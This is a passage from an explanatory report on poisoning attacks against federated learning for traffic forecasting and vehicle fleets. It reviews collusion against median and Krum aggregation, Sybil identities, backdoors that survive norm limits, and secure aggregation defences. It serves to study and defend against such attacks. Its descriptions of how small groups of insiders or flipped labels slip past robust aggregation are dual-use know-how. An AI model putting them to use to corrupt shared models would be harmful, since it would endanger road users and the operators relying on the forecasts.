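| District 3, flow | 14.81 | 21.07 | 15.89 |
| District 7, speed | 2.60 | 3.03 | 2.71 |

Federated averaging gives errors 16% to 42% higher than those of pooled training. One reason is that each operator's model learns how traffic at one sensor affects traffic at another, and these relationships differ from one road network to the next. Each model also lacks data from neighbouring networks. A jam on a city's ring road may soon reach the motorway, but the motorway operator's model doesn't receive readings from the city's sensors.

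FedeRICo stays within 3% to 7% of pooled training because it addresses both problems. Operators keep separate models, each with a shared part and a local part, and never average their parameters. For the shared part, the server combines summaries of the operators' gradients into a common direction, and each operator turns its own gradient partway towards that direction without changing the gradient's length. If an operator's gradient is (3, 0) and the common direction is (0, 1), blending the two directions equally gives about (2.12, 2.12), which still has length 3.

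The local part corrects the shared part's errors, using messages from neighbouring operators about traffic near their common border. The sender filters out the usual daily and weekly pattern, so the message mainly describes short-term disturbances. In Los Angeles, the error rose from 3.19 to 3.28 without these messages, and to 3.49 when the researchers kept the messages but went back to averaging parameters.

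The number of participants made little difference to the error, which stayed between 3.16 and 3.26 in Los Angeles with 4 to 20 participants. However, these "operators" were regions of one sensor network, so they had the same equipment and measured the same things. Orozco and colleagues report that operators did worse training alone than with any joint version on two of the datasets, but they show this only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much a real operator would gain by joining.

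All the operators in the study trained honestly. The only attack tested was on privacy, in which one operator tried to reconstruct a neighbour's readings from the border messages. The attack's error was 25.2 when it used the messages and 15.8 when it used only the time and place. A competent attacker would ignore messages that didn't help, so the result may reflect a weak attack as much as safe messages.

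### When one member is a third of the vote

With three equally weighted operators, a dishonest one supplies a third of every average. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a single participant can move a plain mean to any value, however many others there are. If the participant must keep its update looking ordinary, how far it can move the mean depends heavily on its share of the average.

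The median limits a single dishonest operator's influence but does not remove it. Suppose two honest operators want to change a parameter by +0.10 and +0.30. The third can move the median to any point between those values, but not outside them. This range tends to be wider when the honest operators' roads differ more, such as when one runs city streets and the other a rural motorway. If two of the three operators collude and both send −1.00, the median is −1.00.

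Adding a fourth operator doesn't increase the number of colluders needed to skew the median. The median of four values is the mean of the middle two, and two colluders can control one of those. With two operators, as in FedGRU's main comparison, the median is the same as the mean.

Evidence on collusion in such small groups comes from aircraft engines. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) simulated four airlines or maintenance firms that jointly predict when engines will fail. When two of the four colluded, the median and trimmed mean defences failed as completely as having no defence. Under plain averaging, a backdoor that hid approaching failures worked 94.9% of the time without significantly changing accuracy on ordinary data.

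Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, was the only rule tested that withstood the colluders, though this may depend on how they behaved. With four participants and one assumed attacker, Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbour alone. If two colluders sent identical updates, that distance would be zero, and Krum would adopt their update unless the honest participants' updates were also identical.

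### Contracts, audits and free-riding

A small group of road operators is easier to hold accountable than a fleet of cars, and a city can't easily pose as ten cities. Their contract can require each operator to keep its training records and let an independent auditor inspect them. If an operator also keeps the starting model and settings for each round, the auditor can repeat the training and check that it produces the update the operator sent. This is feasible for five operators but would take a huge amount of computing for 100,000 cars.

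The auditor must also check whether the records are true. One way is to compare counts from neighbouring roads, because vehicles that leave one operator's motorway must arrive on the next. If one operator counts 1,000 vehicles at the border and the other counts 600 just beyond it, with no exit in between, at least one count is wrong.

*B^2SFL* (2023) proposes storing data and model parameters permanently in a blockchain and claims that this makes label flipping impossible. This claim is too strong, because a permanent record can prevent later changes to a traffic count but can't show that the count was true when it was recorded. Storing the counts in a ledger that other members hold would also share the data that federated learning is meant to keep separate.

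Members may also free-ride by taking the shared model without contributing. Mitra and colleagues mention an earlier reputation scheme to counter this, tested on aircraft-engine data. Suppose two of three operators send changes of +0.03 and +0.06, and the third returns the model unchanged. The mean is +0.03, but it would have been +0.045 with the two contributors alone. Training moves in the same direction but more slowly, and the model learns nothing from the free-rider's roads.

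No one knows how often road operators would free-ride. Those with the most data may be most tempted, since the organisation with the most recordings in the FedE2E driving experiment gained least from the others' models. A contract could require operators to train on a minimum amount of data, and an audit could check that they did.

### Experiments on poisoned forecasts

No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a road-traffic forecast trained jointly by organisations. In their 2023 survey, Zhang and colleagues note that many transport studies don't consider malicious participants. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) covers attacks on a related task, forecasting the load on mobile-phone networks.

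The closest experiment on road traffic, *Cybersecurity Threats in Connected and Automated Vehicles based Federated Learning Systems* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021), had cars as participants rather than road operators. It simulated the morning peak on 223 stretches of road in downtown Toronto. Up to ten cars at a time trained a model that predicts average speed on a stretch, and a roadside unit averaged their updates. The attacker sent random parameters, either as one car or, in a Sybil attack, as several invented ones.

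| Attack | Rise in error, light traffic | Rise in error, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Sybil attack | 0.22 | 0.045 |

Both attacks did nearly five times as much damage in light traffic as in heavy traffic. In light traffic the roadside unit used every car present, while in heavy traffic it picked ten at random and often left out the attacker. This supports the concern about small groups, although a dishonest operator would normally take part in every round, whatever the group's size.

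The size of the damage is hard to interpret because Al Mallah and colleagues give errors in kilometres per hour, yet the error of their pooled model, 0.00475 km/h, is implausibly small for city traffic. The rise of 0.22 is about 18 km/h if the figures are really fractions of the 0 to 80 km/h speed range, but too small for any driver to notice if the stated unit is right. They also argue that their attacks get past existing defences, but do not test this.

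Research on data poisoning in transport more broadly is recent. The survey *Data poisoning attacks in intelligent transportation systems* identifies which data sources are open to attack and discusses the limitations of existing attack models. In *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on lane-change detection, not traffic forecasting. They warn that anyone who contributes journeys to a mapping service can contribute false ones. A mobility company that trains honestly on such data could therefore still send a poisoned update, and an audit of its conduct would find nothing wrong.

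### From a wrong forecast to the road

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of a wrong forecast. The attack fed false live readings to models after training had finished. In one Bay Area example, it lowered the reported speed on a stretch with five sensors, and at sensors next to it, from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of ordinary congestion. The table converts the resulting forecasts into travel times over five miles.

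| Model | Forecast speed | Time for five miles |
|---|---|---|
| True speed, for comparison | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes |
| No defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes |
| Trained to resist this attack | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes |
| The same, with a detector for false readings | 60.3 mph | 5.0 minutes |

The 26% increase in travel time that Zhang reports is for the model trained to resist the attack. Without a defence, the predicted time more than doubles. The average error over the whole network barely changed, so an operator would have to check individual roads to notice the attack.

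An operator could falsify its own sensors' readings without hacking anything. If each member of a joint system runs the model on its own data, this would mainly distort the forecast for that operator's roads. It could also affect neighbours if operators exchange live information, as they do in FedeRICo. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) reports that, in a model that reads the whole network, forecasts for sensors near the attacked ones lost up to about 47% of their accuracy.

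Zhang suggests that an attacker might want to make a rival route look slower, clear a road for its own use, or send traffic past a chosen place. These motives are hypothetical. A dishonest member would normally have no access to a rival's sensors, so to make the rival's road look slower in the forecast, it would have to poison the joint training or send false border messages.

The effect on drivers is also assumed, not measured. Zhang considers a 26% increase enough to trigger rerouting, but on this stretch it amounts to 1.2 minutes. A navigation service would switch a driver to an alternative that takes 5 minutes, but not to one that takes 7. The amount of traffic that moves would then depend on how many drivers follow the advice and how much spare capacity the other road has.

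The evidence that false live data can mislead traffic systems is more direct. Zhang cites an attack that caused congestion by feeding false data to signals that rely on connected vehicles, and a 2020 art project in which 99 smartphones created a fake traffic jam on Google Maps. Neither involved a poisoned forecast. A signal controller that also uses live counts could correct a wrong forecast within minutes, while one that sets its timings from the forecast alone might give green time to an empty road.

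Comparing forecasts with actual traffic would expose many errors, but this check is less reliable once drivers act on the forecasts. If a false forecast of a jam persuades drivers to avoid a road, the road stays clear, and the operator can't easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.

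## How many vehicles an attacker would need

Most of the attacks described so far need a large minority of malicious participants. The share was 10% in the path-planning experiment, 25% in the stop-sign experiment and 30% in the road-surface studies. *FIDELIS* (2025), which proposes a blockchain-based defence, assumes 25% in one experiment and tests shares from 5% to 45% in another, with no more than 150 participants. In a fleet of a million cars, 30% would be 300,000 cars. No attacker could plausibly buy or hack that many one at a time, but cars of the same model run the same software, and one flaw might expose them all.

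### From 100 cars to a million

In the road-surface experiments with 100 cars, 30 are malicious and the server draws 20 per round, so it can expect 20 × 0.30 = 6 malicious cars. The actual number varies from round to round. The chance of drawing exactly k malicious cars is

> P(k) = C(30, k) × C(70, 20 − k) / C(100, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cars from n. Adding up the chances for 11 or more gives 0.85%, so malicious cars form a majority in about one round in 118. Over 60 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0085)⁶⁰, or about 40%, if the server bans nobody. The result depends heavily on the share of malicious cars.

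| Malicious cars out of 100 | Expected in a round of 20 | Chance of a majority in one round | Chance of at least one majority in 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.85% | 40% |
| 40 | 8 | 10% | 99.8% |

Rules such as the median assume that most updates in a round are honest, so they can fail when most of the cars in a round are malicious. This can happen even if malicious cars are a minority of the fleet. One bad round does not necessarily ruin the model, since later honest training can repair some of the damage.

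Suppose that 1,000 of a million cars (0.1%) are malicious and that the server draws 1,000 cars per round. On average, a round includes one malicious car. About 37% of rounds include none, and only about one round in 1,700 includes six or more. A majority would require 501 malicious cars in the same round, which is practically impossible.

The malicious car also has little influence. In the earlier calculation, insiders who made up 30% of a round lowered the model's probability for a clear picture of water to 70%. By the same calculation, one insider among 1,000 cars would lower it only to 99.9%.

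### The case that attackers are too few to matter

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Their example is Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word through federated learning and has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. (Two of the four authors work at Google.)

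They propose much lower ceilings for systems with thousands of participants or more. An attacker who can only falsify the training data on a device might control up to 0.1% of participants, or 1,000 cars in a fleet of a million. One who breaks into the device and writes the update directly might control up to 0.01%, or 100 cars, because this takes much deeper access. In the road-surface experiments, the insiders who falsify labels make up 30% of participants, which is 300 times the 0.1% ceiling.

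The argument for these ceilings is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hacked phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. It would also have to evade security checks and might need engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with such skills could instead steal passwords or demand ransoms. The argument is even stronger for an attacker who gathers vehicles one by one, because cars cost far more than phones. However, the ceilings come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of hacked devices.

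The table shows the accuracy they report for a server that simply averages the updates.

| Data | No attack | False data, 0.1% of participants | False updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That is fair for false data, but false updates reduced accuracy by 10 points on the handwriting task, where 0.01% of the 34,000 participants is three or four devices. The paper's figures for this task are also inconsistent. Its results section gives a loss of about 2 points from false updates and 5 from false data, while its introduction, the source of the table's figures, gives 10 and 2.

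The other figures for false updates are hard to interpret too. The photograph experiment had 1,000 participants, so 0.01% would be a tenth of a participant. The researchers also score each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. If an attack destroyed the model halfway through training, the score would reflect only the accuracy before that. This scoring method is reasonable if the server can recognise its best model and go back to it, which requires good test data.

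Their case for simple defences is stronger. Norm-bounding shrinks any update above a size limit. If the limit is 2 and an attacker sends an update of size 50, the server multiplies it by 2/50. In a round of 1,000 equally weighted cars, that update can then move the average by at most 0.002. With norm-bounding or either of two more complicated rules, no attack within the proposed ceilings caused a loss of more than about 1 point. Even when 1% of participants were malicious, most losses stayed below 1 point.

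The team also recommends limiting how much data each participant can contribute. If the server weights updates by the amount of data, the 0.1% of participants who each hold 100 times as much as the others would have 9% of the total weight. Weighting all participants equally, as the road-surface studies do, removes this advantage.

### Where a small share could still do harm

These experiments cover only attacks that lower accuracy on every kind of input. The attacks that matter most on the road target one class or one trigger, and norm-bounding doesn't help much against them if the poisoned update is of ordinary size. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, without affecting overall accuracy.

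For a targeted attack, the share of malicious cars matters less than the share of the relevant examples they hold. Suppose the server draws 1,000 cars in a dry month, and only two honest ones have a picture of a flooded road. One malicious car has an old picture of a flooded road and labels it "dry". The other 997 cars have no such pictures and do little to correct the false label. The model's probability for "water" settles at about 67%, where the pull of the two correct labels equals the pull of the false one (2 × ⅓ = 1 × ⅔). This calculation ignores what the model learns from other pictures, and none of the road-surface studies tested a fleet that large. But it shows why one car in 1,000 could have far more than 0.1% of the influence on a rare class.

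Malicious cars may also make up a different share of participants than of the fleet. In the system Liu and Papadimitratos describe in their 2025 study, the server announces a training task and cars volunteer for it. If all 1,000 malicious cars in a fleet of a million volunteer, but only 1% of the honest ones do, malicious cars make up 9% of the volunteers, compared with 0.1% of the fleet. Choosing cars from a single region could also raise their share if the attacker's cars are concentrated there. Random selection protects the model only if most of the cars the server selects from are honest.

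In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take a position between Shejwalkar's team and the usual experiments, considering 1% to 10% malicious participants realistic if the server selects participants at random. They calculate that, if the server draws 10 of 100 participants, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of getting at least four into a given round, or 69 if the server can't draw the same participant twice. Few attackers need that much certainty, though, and with 40 malicious participants a round would include four on average.

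They also give the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row as 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular participant is drawn all five times. If ten of the 100 participants are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%. A label-flipping attack doesn't require consecutive rounds anyway.

Their backdoor experiments are more informative. With random selection, uneven data and unreliable connections, several attacks that looked strong under ideal conditions became weak or erratic. On shopping records, one attack worked well only at a particular share of malicious participants, and at that share it reduced ordinary accuracy so much that an operator would have noticed. But on images and text, several attacks still succeeded often. An attack that uses unusual inputs also remained effective on hospital records, which fits the concern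 about rare road conditions.

Chen and colleagues tested these attacks against plain averaging, so their results don't contradict the claim that simple defences are enough. But operators may not be using such defences, since only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms the paper lists offer a rule such as Krum for resisting malicious participants.

Having many participants doesn't protect the model if a large share of them are malicious. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 participants and selected 1% of them for each round. Against one defence, its measure of damage rose from 22 when 5% of participants were malicious to 73 when 20% were, at which point the model was nearly unusable. Even the lowest malicious share it tested, 1%, is ten times the higher ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

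### One flaw, many cars

Arguments based on the cost of each device assume that an attacker must compromise devices one at a time. In November 2026, the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah published flaws in the online systems of two unnamed carmakers. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the flaws let them unlock and start any of the companies' connected cars in several parts of the world. According to Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık*, a management console still accepted "admin" as both username and password, which let the researchers take over customers' accounts and send commands through the ordinary phone app. They could reach cars in the United States, Canada and Australia, although they tested the full method only on US accounts and vehicles.

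Two years earlier, the same researchers had found a way to locate, unlock and start any Subaru connected to the company's Starlink service in the United States, Canada and Japan, as Curry describes in *Hacking Subaru*.

But an attacker who can unlock a car can't necessarily control how it trains a model. To poison training, an attacker has to change the stored images or labels, the training software, or the update itself, and the commands in the phone app can't change any of these. The flaws were on the carmakers' servers, and both companies fixed them within about two hours of the researchers' report, without updating any cars. An attacker who lost access that quickly would have had little time to influence a training run that lasts days or weeks, though a criminal who found such a flaw first would not have reported it and might have kept access for longer.

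An audit that the security company Kaspersky presented in October 2025 comes closer to what poisoning would require. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes a flaw in a contractor's public application that exposed all of one manufacturer's connected vehicles. Attackers could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while someone was driving. According to CIO Africa's *Grand theft auto*, the auditors also found a way to send fake software to the telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the outside world. Someone who can replace that software might also be able to alter the training program, if it runs on that unit or on a computer the unit can reach. This is an inference, since neither account mentions joint training.

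Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone able to control a double-digit percentage of participants, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably also control the server and would not need to poison updates. A contractor's flaw weakens that argument, because it can give an attacker access to the cars but not to the training server. Still, an attacker who can switch off engines has more direct ways to cause harm than mislabelling puddles. Poisoning would make sense mainly if the attacker wanted to affect cars that don't have the flaw, such as another brand's cars in the same training system, or wanted the damage to remain after the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

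A shared flaw also doesn't always give an attacker many cars at once. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes alarms that all relied on the same security key, so researchers who cracked one alarm could get into any of them. But an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range of each car, so a flaw like this is nearly useless for poisoning a fleet's shared model, though it is useful for theft.

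It is unknown how common suitable flaws are. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 reported flaws in automotive software, according to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*. The largest group, 36.2%, was in external software such as phone apps and online services. They also found that different projects often use the same ready-made components, so one weakness can affect several systems. Srijita Basu, one of the researchers, stressed that not every flaw allows a remote attack or gives access to driving controls, and the study doesn't show how many cars an attacker could reach.

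Suppose 300,000 of a million cars share a telematics unit and an attacker uses it to control their training. If the server draws 1,000 cars each round, an average of 300 will be malicious, and the number will be between about 270 and 330 in nearly every round. Drawing more cars makes it less likely that malicious cars form a majority by chance, but it also gives the attacker close to 30% of the influence every time. If one flaw affected the whole fleet, as in the Kaspersky audit, no defence could rely on an honest majority.

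The choice between 0.1% and 30% depends partly on the kind of attack. The low figure suits attackers who gain control of cars one by one, and the high figure suits attackers who exploit a flaw in shared software. Averaging the two would be misleading. If there were a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposed 30% of the fleet, the expected share would be 0.3%, but a defence designed for 0.3% would fail if such a flaw appeared. A carmaker could reduce this risk by limiting how many cars with the same telematics unit take part in a training round, though the model would then learn less from the carmaker's most popular cars.

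### One attacker posing as many cars

Instead of hacking cars, an attacker could invent them and take part under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. In the Toronto traffic simulation described earlier, this did nearly twice as much damage as an attack by a single car. If anyone could join by opening an account, an attacker facing 70 honest cars would need 30 invented ones to reach the 30% share in the road-surface experiments. Against a million honest cars, the attacker would need about 430,000, which a program could create if accounts were free.

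Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that real systems already prevent an attacker from running millions of fake accounts. They think a company that can't prevent this should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. Vehicle networks have an advantage because cars need credentials for their safety messages anyway. Liu and Papadimitratos use these credentials for joint training.

1. The car enrols with an authority, which knows its real identity.
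2. The authority gives it pseudonym certificates, each valid for a period of minutes to hours.
3. The car uses its current certificate, which doesn't show which car it is, to open an encrypted connection to the training server.
4. If the car misbehaves, the authority can look up the vehicle behind the certificate and revoke its credentials.

Enrolment forces an attacker to obtain a real car or stolen credentials for each false identity, but only if a car can't use several certificates at once. A car with 20 certificates valid at the same time could join a round as 20 different cars, so the certificates that protect its owner's privacy would also make the Sybil attack easier. The authority therefore has to issue certificates for separate periods, or the server needs another way to ensure that each car joins each round only once.

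Credentials don't protect against a flaw in shared software, because a hacked car still has valid certificates. The authority could revoke them, but only after someone had identified the car as malicious, and it might then have to do the same for hundreds of thousands of cars at once.

### Rating a car that is meant to be anonymous

Cars change certificates so that an observer can't tell that morning and evening messages came from the same vehicle. However, rating a car requires linking its updates, so Liu and Papadimitratos let the server do this within one training run but not between runs.

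But a certificate that lasts minutes or hours could easily expire before 60 rounds are over, so the car needs an identifier that lasts for the whole training run. One possibility is a code that the car computes from a secret key and the name of the run. A car would produce the same code throughout one run and an unrelated-looking code in the next. The authority would have to certify the key, because otherwise an attacker could make up new keys and generate any number of codes from one car.

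Even limited linking would let the server connect the times when a car took part, which in the experiment is 12 times on average. If the car connects through roadside units, the server could also link up to 12 places, which might include the street where the owner lives. A longer training run makes the ratings more useful, but it also lets the server learn more about the car's movements.

### When a banned car returns

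FedTrident starts each run with an empty list of banned cars and the same rating for every car. A car banned in March can therefore take part in a new run in April. Even if the server catches it every time, banning it again will take about 15 rounds. During those rounds, the filter can miss some insiders' updates.

Short runs make the problem worse. A carmaker might improve an existing model with ten rounds of training each week instead of training a new one for 60 rounds. The server bans a new car only after three suspicious turns in a row, and about two thirds of insiders would be drawn fewer than three times in ten rounds. Insiders could also learn from each ban and change their behaviour before the next run, when the server would no longer have a record of what they did before.

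Revoking the car's credentials would keep it out permanently, but the car would also lose the certificates it needs for its safety messages, so other vehicles might ignore its warnings of emergency braking. A training ban is weak evidence for such a severe penalty, because the server can mistake honest cars from one snowy valley for insiders. Those cars benefit from being allowed back in the next run.

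A training ban could instead leave the car's other credentials, such as its safety certificates, in place. The server would report the banned car's code to the authority, which would refuse to certify that car for the next training run. The authority would learn which car it was but the server wouldn't, so the owner's privacy would be protected only if the two didn't share their records. The authority would also need a rule for ending bans, because a mechanic may have removed the malware or the car may have a new owner. An inspection of the car's software would be a better reason to readmit it than the start of a new run.

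## Hiding each car's update from the server while still checking it

To protect the fleet from dishonest cars, FedTrident has to read every car's update and decide which ones to leave out. But anyone who can read an update may be able to work out part of what the car recorded, so this access puts owners' privacy at risk if the server is dishonest. Liu and Papadimitratos avoid this conflict by assuming that everyone can trust the server. Without that assumption, the server has to combine updates it can't read, and someone still has to check them.

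### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Later systems build on a version for phones described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

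Suppose cars A, B and C want to change a parameter by +10, −6 and +24 thousandths. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12, and numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative ones, so 94 means −6. A and B agree on the mask 45, A and C on 81, and B and C on 52.

| Car | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +45, +81 | 36 |
| B | −6 | −45, +52 | 1 |
| C | +24 | −81, −52 | 91 |

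The numbers sent add up to 128, which wraps around to 28, the true total. Car A's 36 alone reveals nothing about its update, because every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely whatever the update was.

The server can still learn from the total. It might find out that one of 20 cars passed a certain house, but not which one. With only three organisations, any two that share their updates with each other can subtract them from the total to get the third's.

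Masking adds little traffic because each pair of cars only has to agree on a short secret, from which both generate the same mask the length of the model. For 20 cars and the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18, each rounded to 16 bits, the paper's formula gives an upload of about 29 MB per car, compared with 22 MB without masking.

### When a car enters a tunnel

If car C loses its connection before it sends 91, the server has only 36 + 1 = 37. The true total for A and B is 4, but their masks with C no longer cancel. In case a car drops out, each car splits the key that generates its masks into shares beforehand and gives one to every other car. A set number of shares can rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The server collects shares of C's key, works out that the leftover masks are 81 and 52, and subtracts their sum, 133, from 37 to get −96, which wraps around to 4.

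Now C leaves the tunnel and its masked update, 91, arrives late. The server already has C's masks, so it can compute 91 + 81 + 52 = 224, which wraps around to 24, C's private update. A dishonest server could get the same result at any time by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give every car a second mask of its own, which the car also splits into shares. If C's second mask is 17, C sends 8 instead of 91. If the server then removes the other masks, it gets 41, which still hides C's update. For each car, the server may ask the other cars for shares of the key or of the second mask, but never both.

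A server could still tell some cars that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, dealt with this by requiring shares from two thirds of the participants. The 2017 version adds a step in which participants sign the list of those still connected and check one another's signatures, and it needs shares from only just over half. If the server may also collude with some participants, the requirement rises to just over two thirds. In a round of 20 cars, 14 must therefore stay connected to the end, and the system is safe against a server that colludes with up to six.

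The server could also invent participants. If 19 of the 20 "cars" were fake, it could subtract their updates from the total to get the real car's update. The 2017 design prevents this with an independent registry of identities. Phones lack such a registry, but connected cars already have one in their certificates. However, a carmaker with a large test fleet has real certificates and could fill a round with its own cars and one customer's. To prevent that, an independent body would need to choose the participants or check the selection.

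Secure aggregation also doesn't guarantee that the server reports the correct total or sends every car the same model. If the server sent 19 cars an altered model that made them return zeros, the total would equal the twentieth car's update. Cars could guard against this by comparing a signed fingerprint of the model before they train. *EIFL* (2026) aims to protect both the privacy and the integrity of the shared model against dishonest servers.

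Dropouts slow the server down, because it has to regenerate each missing participant's masks with all the others. With 500 participants and 100,000 parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues measured 2 seconds of server time when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. At the same rate, a round of 20 cars training ResNet-18 would take about 30 seconds if six dropped out, which is tolerable. Keeping 14 cars connected through several exchanges of messages is harder, but it would be easier if the cars finished training before the exchanges began.

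### What the server can no longer check

The protocol doesn't check what participants send. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a participant could double its true values without being noticed, or make a round fail by sending malformed messages. The server also loses most of the methods it would use to find an attacker among the participants.

| Step in FedTrident | Possible with only the total? | Reason |
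|---|---|---|
| Score the output neurons | No | The score needs the size and direction of each car's change |
| Sort the cars into two groups | No | The server has no individual changes to compare |
| Leave out the suspicious group | No | The server could treat a car as disconnected, but wouldn't know which |
| Test the new model on labelled images | Yes | The test needs only the combined model |
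| Rate and ban cars | No | There is no evidence against any one car |
| Subtract a banned car's past updates | No | There is no record of what each car contributed |

In the earlier example of the "water" neuron, three cars changed it by +1 and one by −1, for a total of +2. Four honest cars that each changed it by +0.5 would produce the same total, so a server that sees only the total can't distinguish the two cases. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold fail for the same reason, since they all need the individual updates.

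Testing the combined model can't replace the lost steps, because the server can only accept or reject a whole round. Almost every round in the road-surface experiments includes an insider, so a server that rejected those rounds would hardly ever update the model.

### Proving that an update is small enough

A car can prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use this to enforce a limit on size. For each parameter, the car sends a commitment, a number computed from the parameter's change w and a random mask r. Nobody can recover w from the commitment, and the car can't later claim a different w. Commitments also combine:

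> g^w₁ h^r₁ × g^w₂ h^r₂ = g^(w₁ + w₂) h^(r₁ + r₂)

where g and h are fixed public values. By multiplying all the cars' commitments, the server obtains a commitment to the total, and it can remove the combined mask as in ordinary secure aggregation. Each car adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden values are within the limit and reveals nothing else. The server discards any update whose proof fails.

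The limit can apply to the change in each parameter or to the update's overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Privacy holds even if the server cheats, but the limit protects the model only if the server carries out the checks.

A limit on update size works well against an insider who enlarges an update to outweigh everyone else's. In one experiment, a single participant among the 30 in a round planted a backdoor immediately by multiplying its update by 30. A suitable limit prevented this. The limit has to shrink during training, since honest updates become smaller as the model improves. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median update size that participants report. Some participants may lie, but a dishonest minority can't move the median far.

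The proofs are expensive for the models that cars would use. The table gives the cost for each car, in each round, of proving that its update's overall size is within a limit, using a rented machine with two processor cores. The first row is a measurement, and the others scale it up in proportion to the number of parameters, as the paper's results suggest.

| Model | Parameters | Time to create the proofs | Upload |
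|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 262,000 | 9 minutes | 75 MB |
| MobileNet-V3 | 1.5 million | 50 minutes | 440 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 6 hours | 3.2 GB |

Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead practical and compare the 75 MB to a few minutes of high-definition video. Their view is reasonable for their model, but a car that joined 12 rounds of training for ResNet-18 would upload about 38 GB.

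There are two ways to save time. One is to train a compressed version of the model, which made a round about ten times faster in a photo-classification task but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. The other is to check a random sample of parameters, which the server chooses only after the cars have committed to their updates. On a faster machine, sampling cut the time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9, although the upload stayed the same size. Sampling works only for checking a limit on each parameter.

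Sampling relies on the assumption that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters. If it does, checking about 3,700 parameters leaves a one in 100 million chance of missing the attack, however large the model is. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack through far fewer parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. But the two output neurons at the centre of the road-surface attack have only 1,026 parameters, about 0.01% of ResNet-18's total. A server that uses sampling should therefore check the whole output layer every time and sample only the rest.

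### Why flipped labels fit within the limit

Suppose an honest car changes two parameters by (+0.6, −0.8) and an insider changes them by (−0.6, +0.8). Both updates have size √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so a limit on size either accepts both or rejects both. Flipped labels change an update's direction, which the limit doesn't check. The insider doesn't have to fake the proof, because its update is small enough.

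The experiments with *RoFL* support this. With a suitable limit in place, insiders who tampered directly with their updates did little better than insiders who trained normally on false labels. But the simpler attack still works under the limit. When 27% of the participants in each round were malicious, they made the model misread handwritten sevens as ones more than half the time. That share is close to the 30% in the road-surface experiments.

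Rare examples are even harder to protect. One insider, who took part in every round alongside 29 honest participants, had almost no success attacking ordinary handwritten sevens. The same attack reached 50% success after 75 rounds when it targeted sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the honest participants' data. In a photo task, an attack on a type of aircraft missing from everyone else's data took 500 rounds to reach 50%. Flooded roads are similarly rare in data from a dry region. Lycklama and colleagues point out that few attackers could take part that often in a large system that selects participants at random, which is true unless the cars share a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

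### Asking the other cars to check

Checking an update's direction as well as its size would catch more bad updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any check of a single update that consists of additions and multiplications with publicly known values. Each car splits its update into shares, together with a proof that the update passes the check, and sends one share to every other car. The other cars verify the proof together but can't read the update. The server removes updates that fail and adds up the rest, so one bad update doesn't ruin the round.

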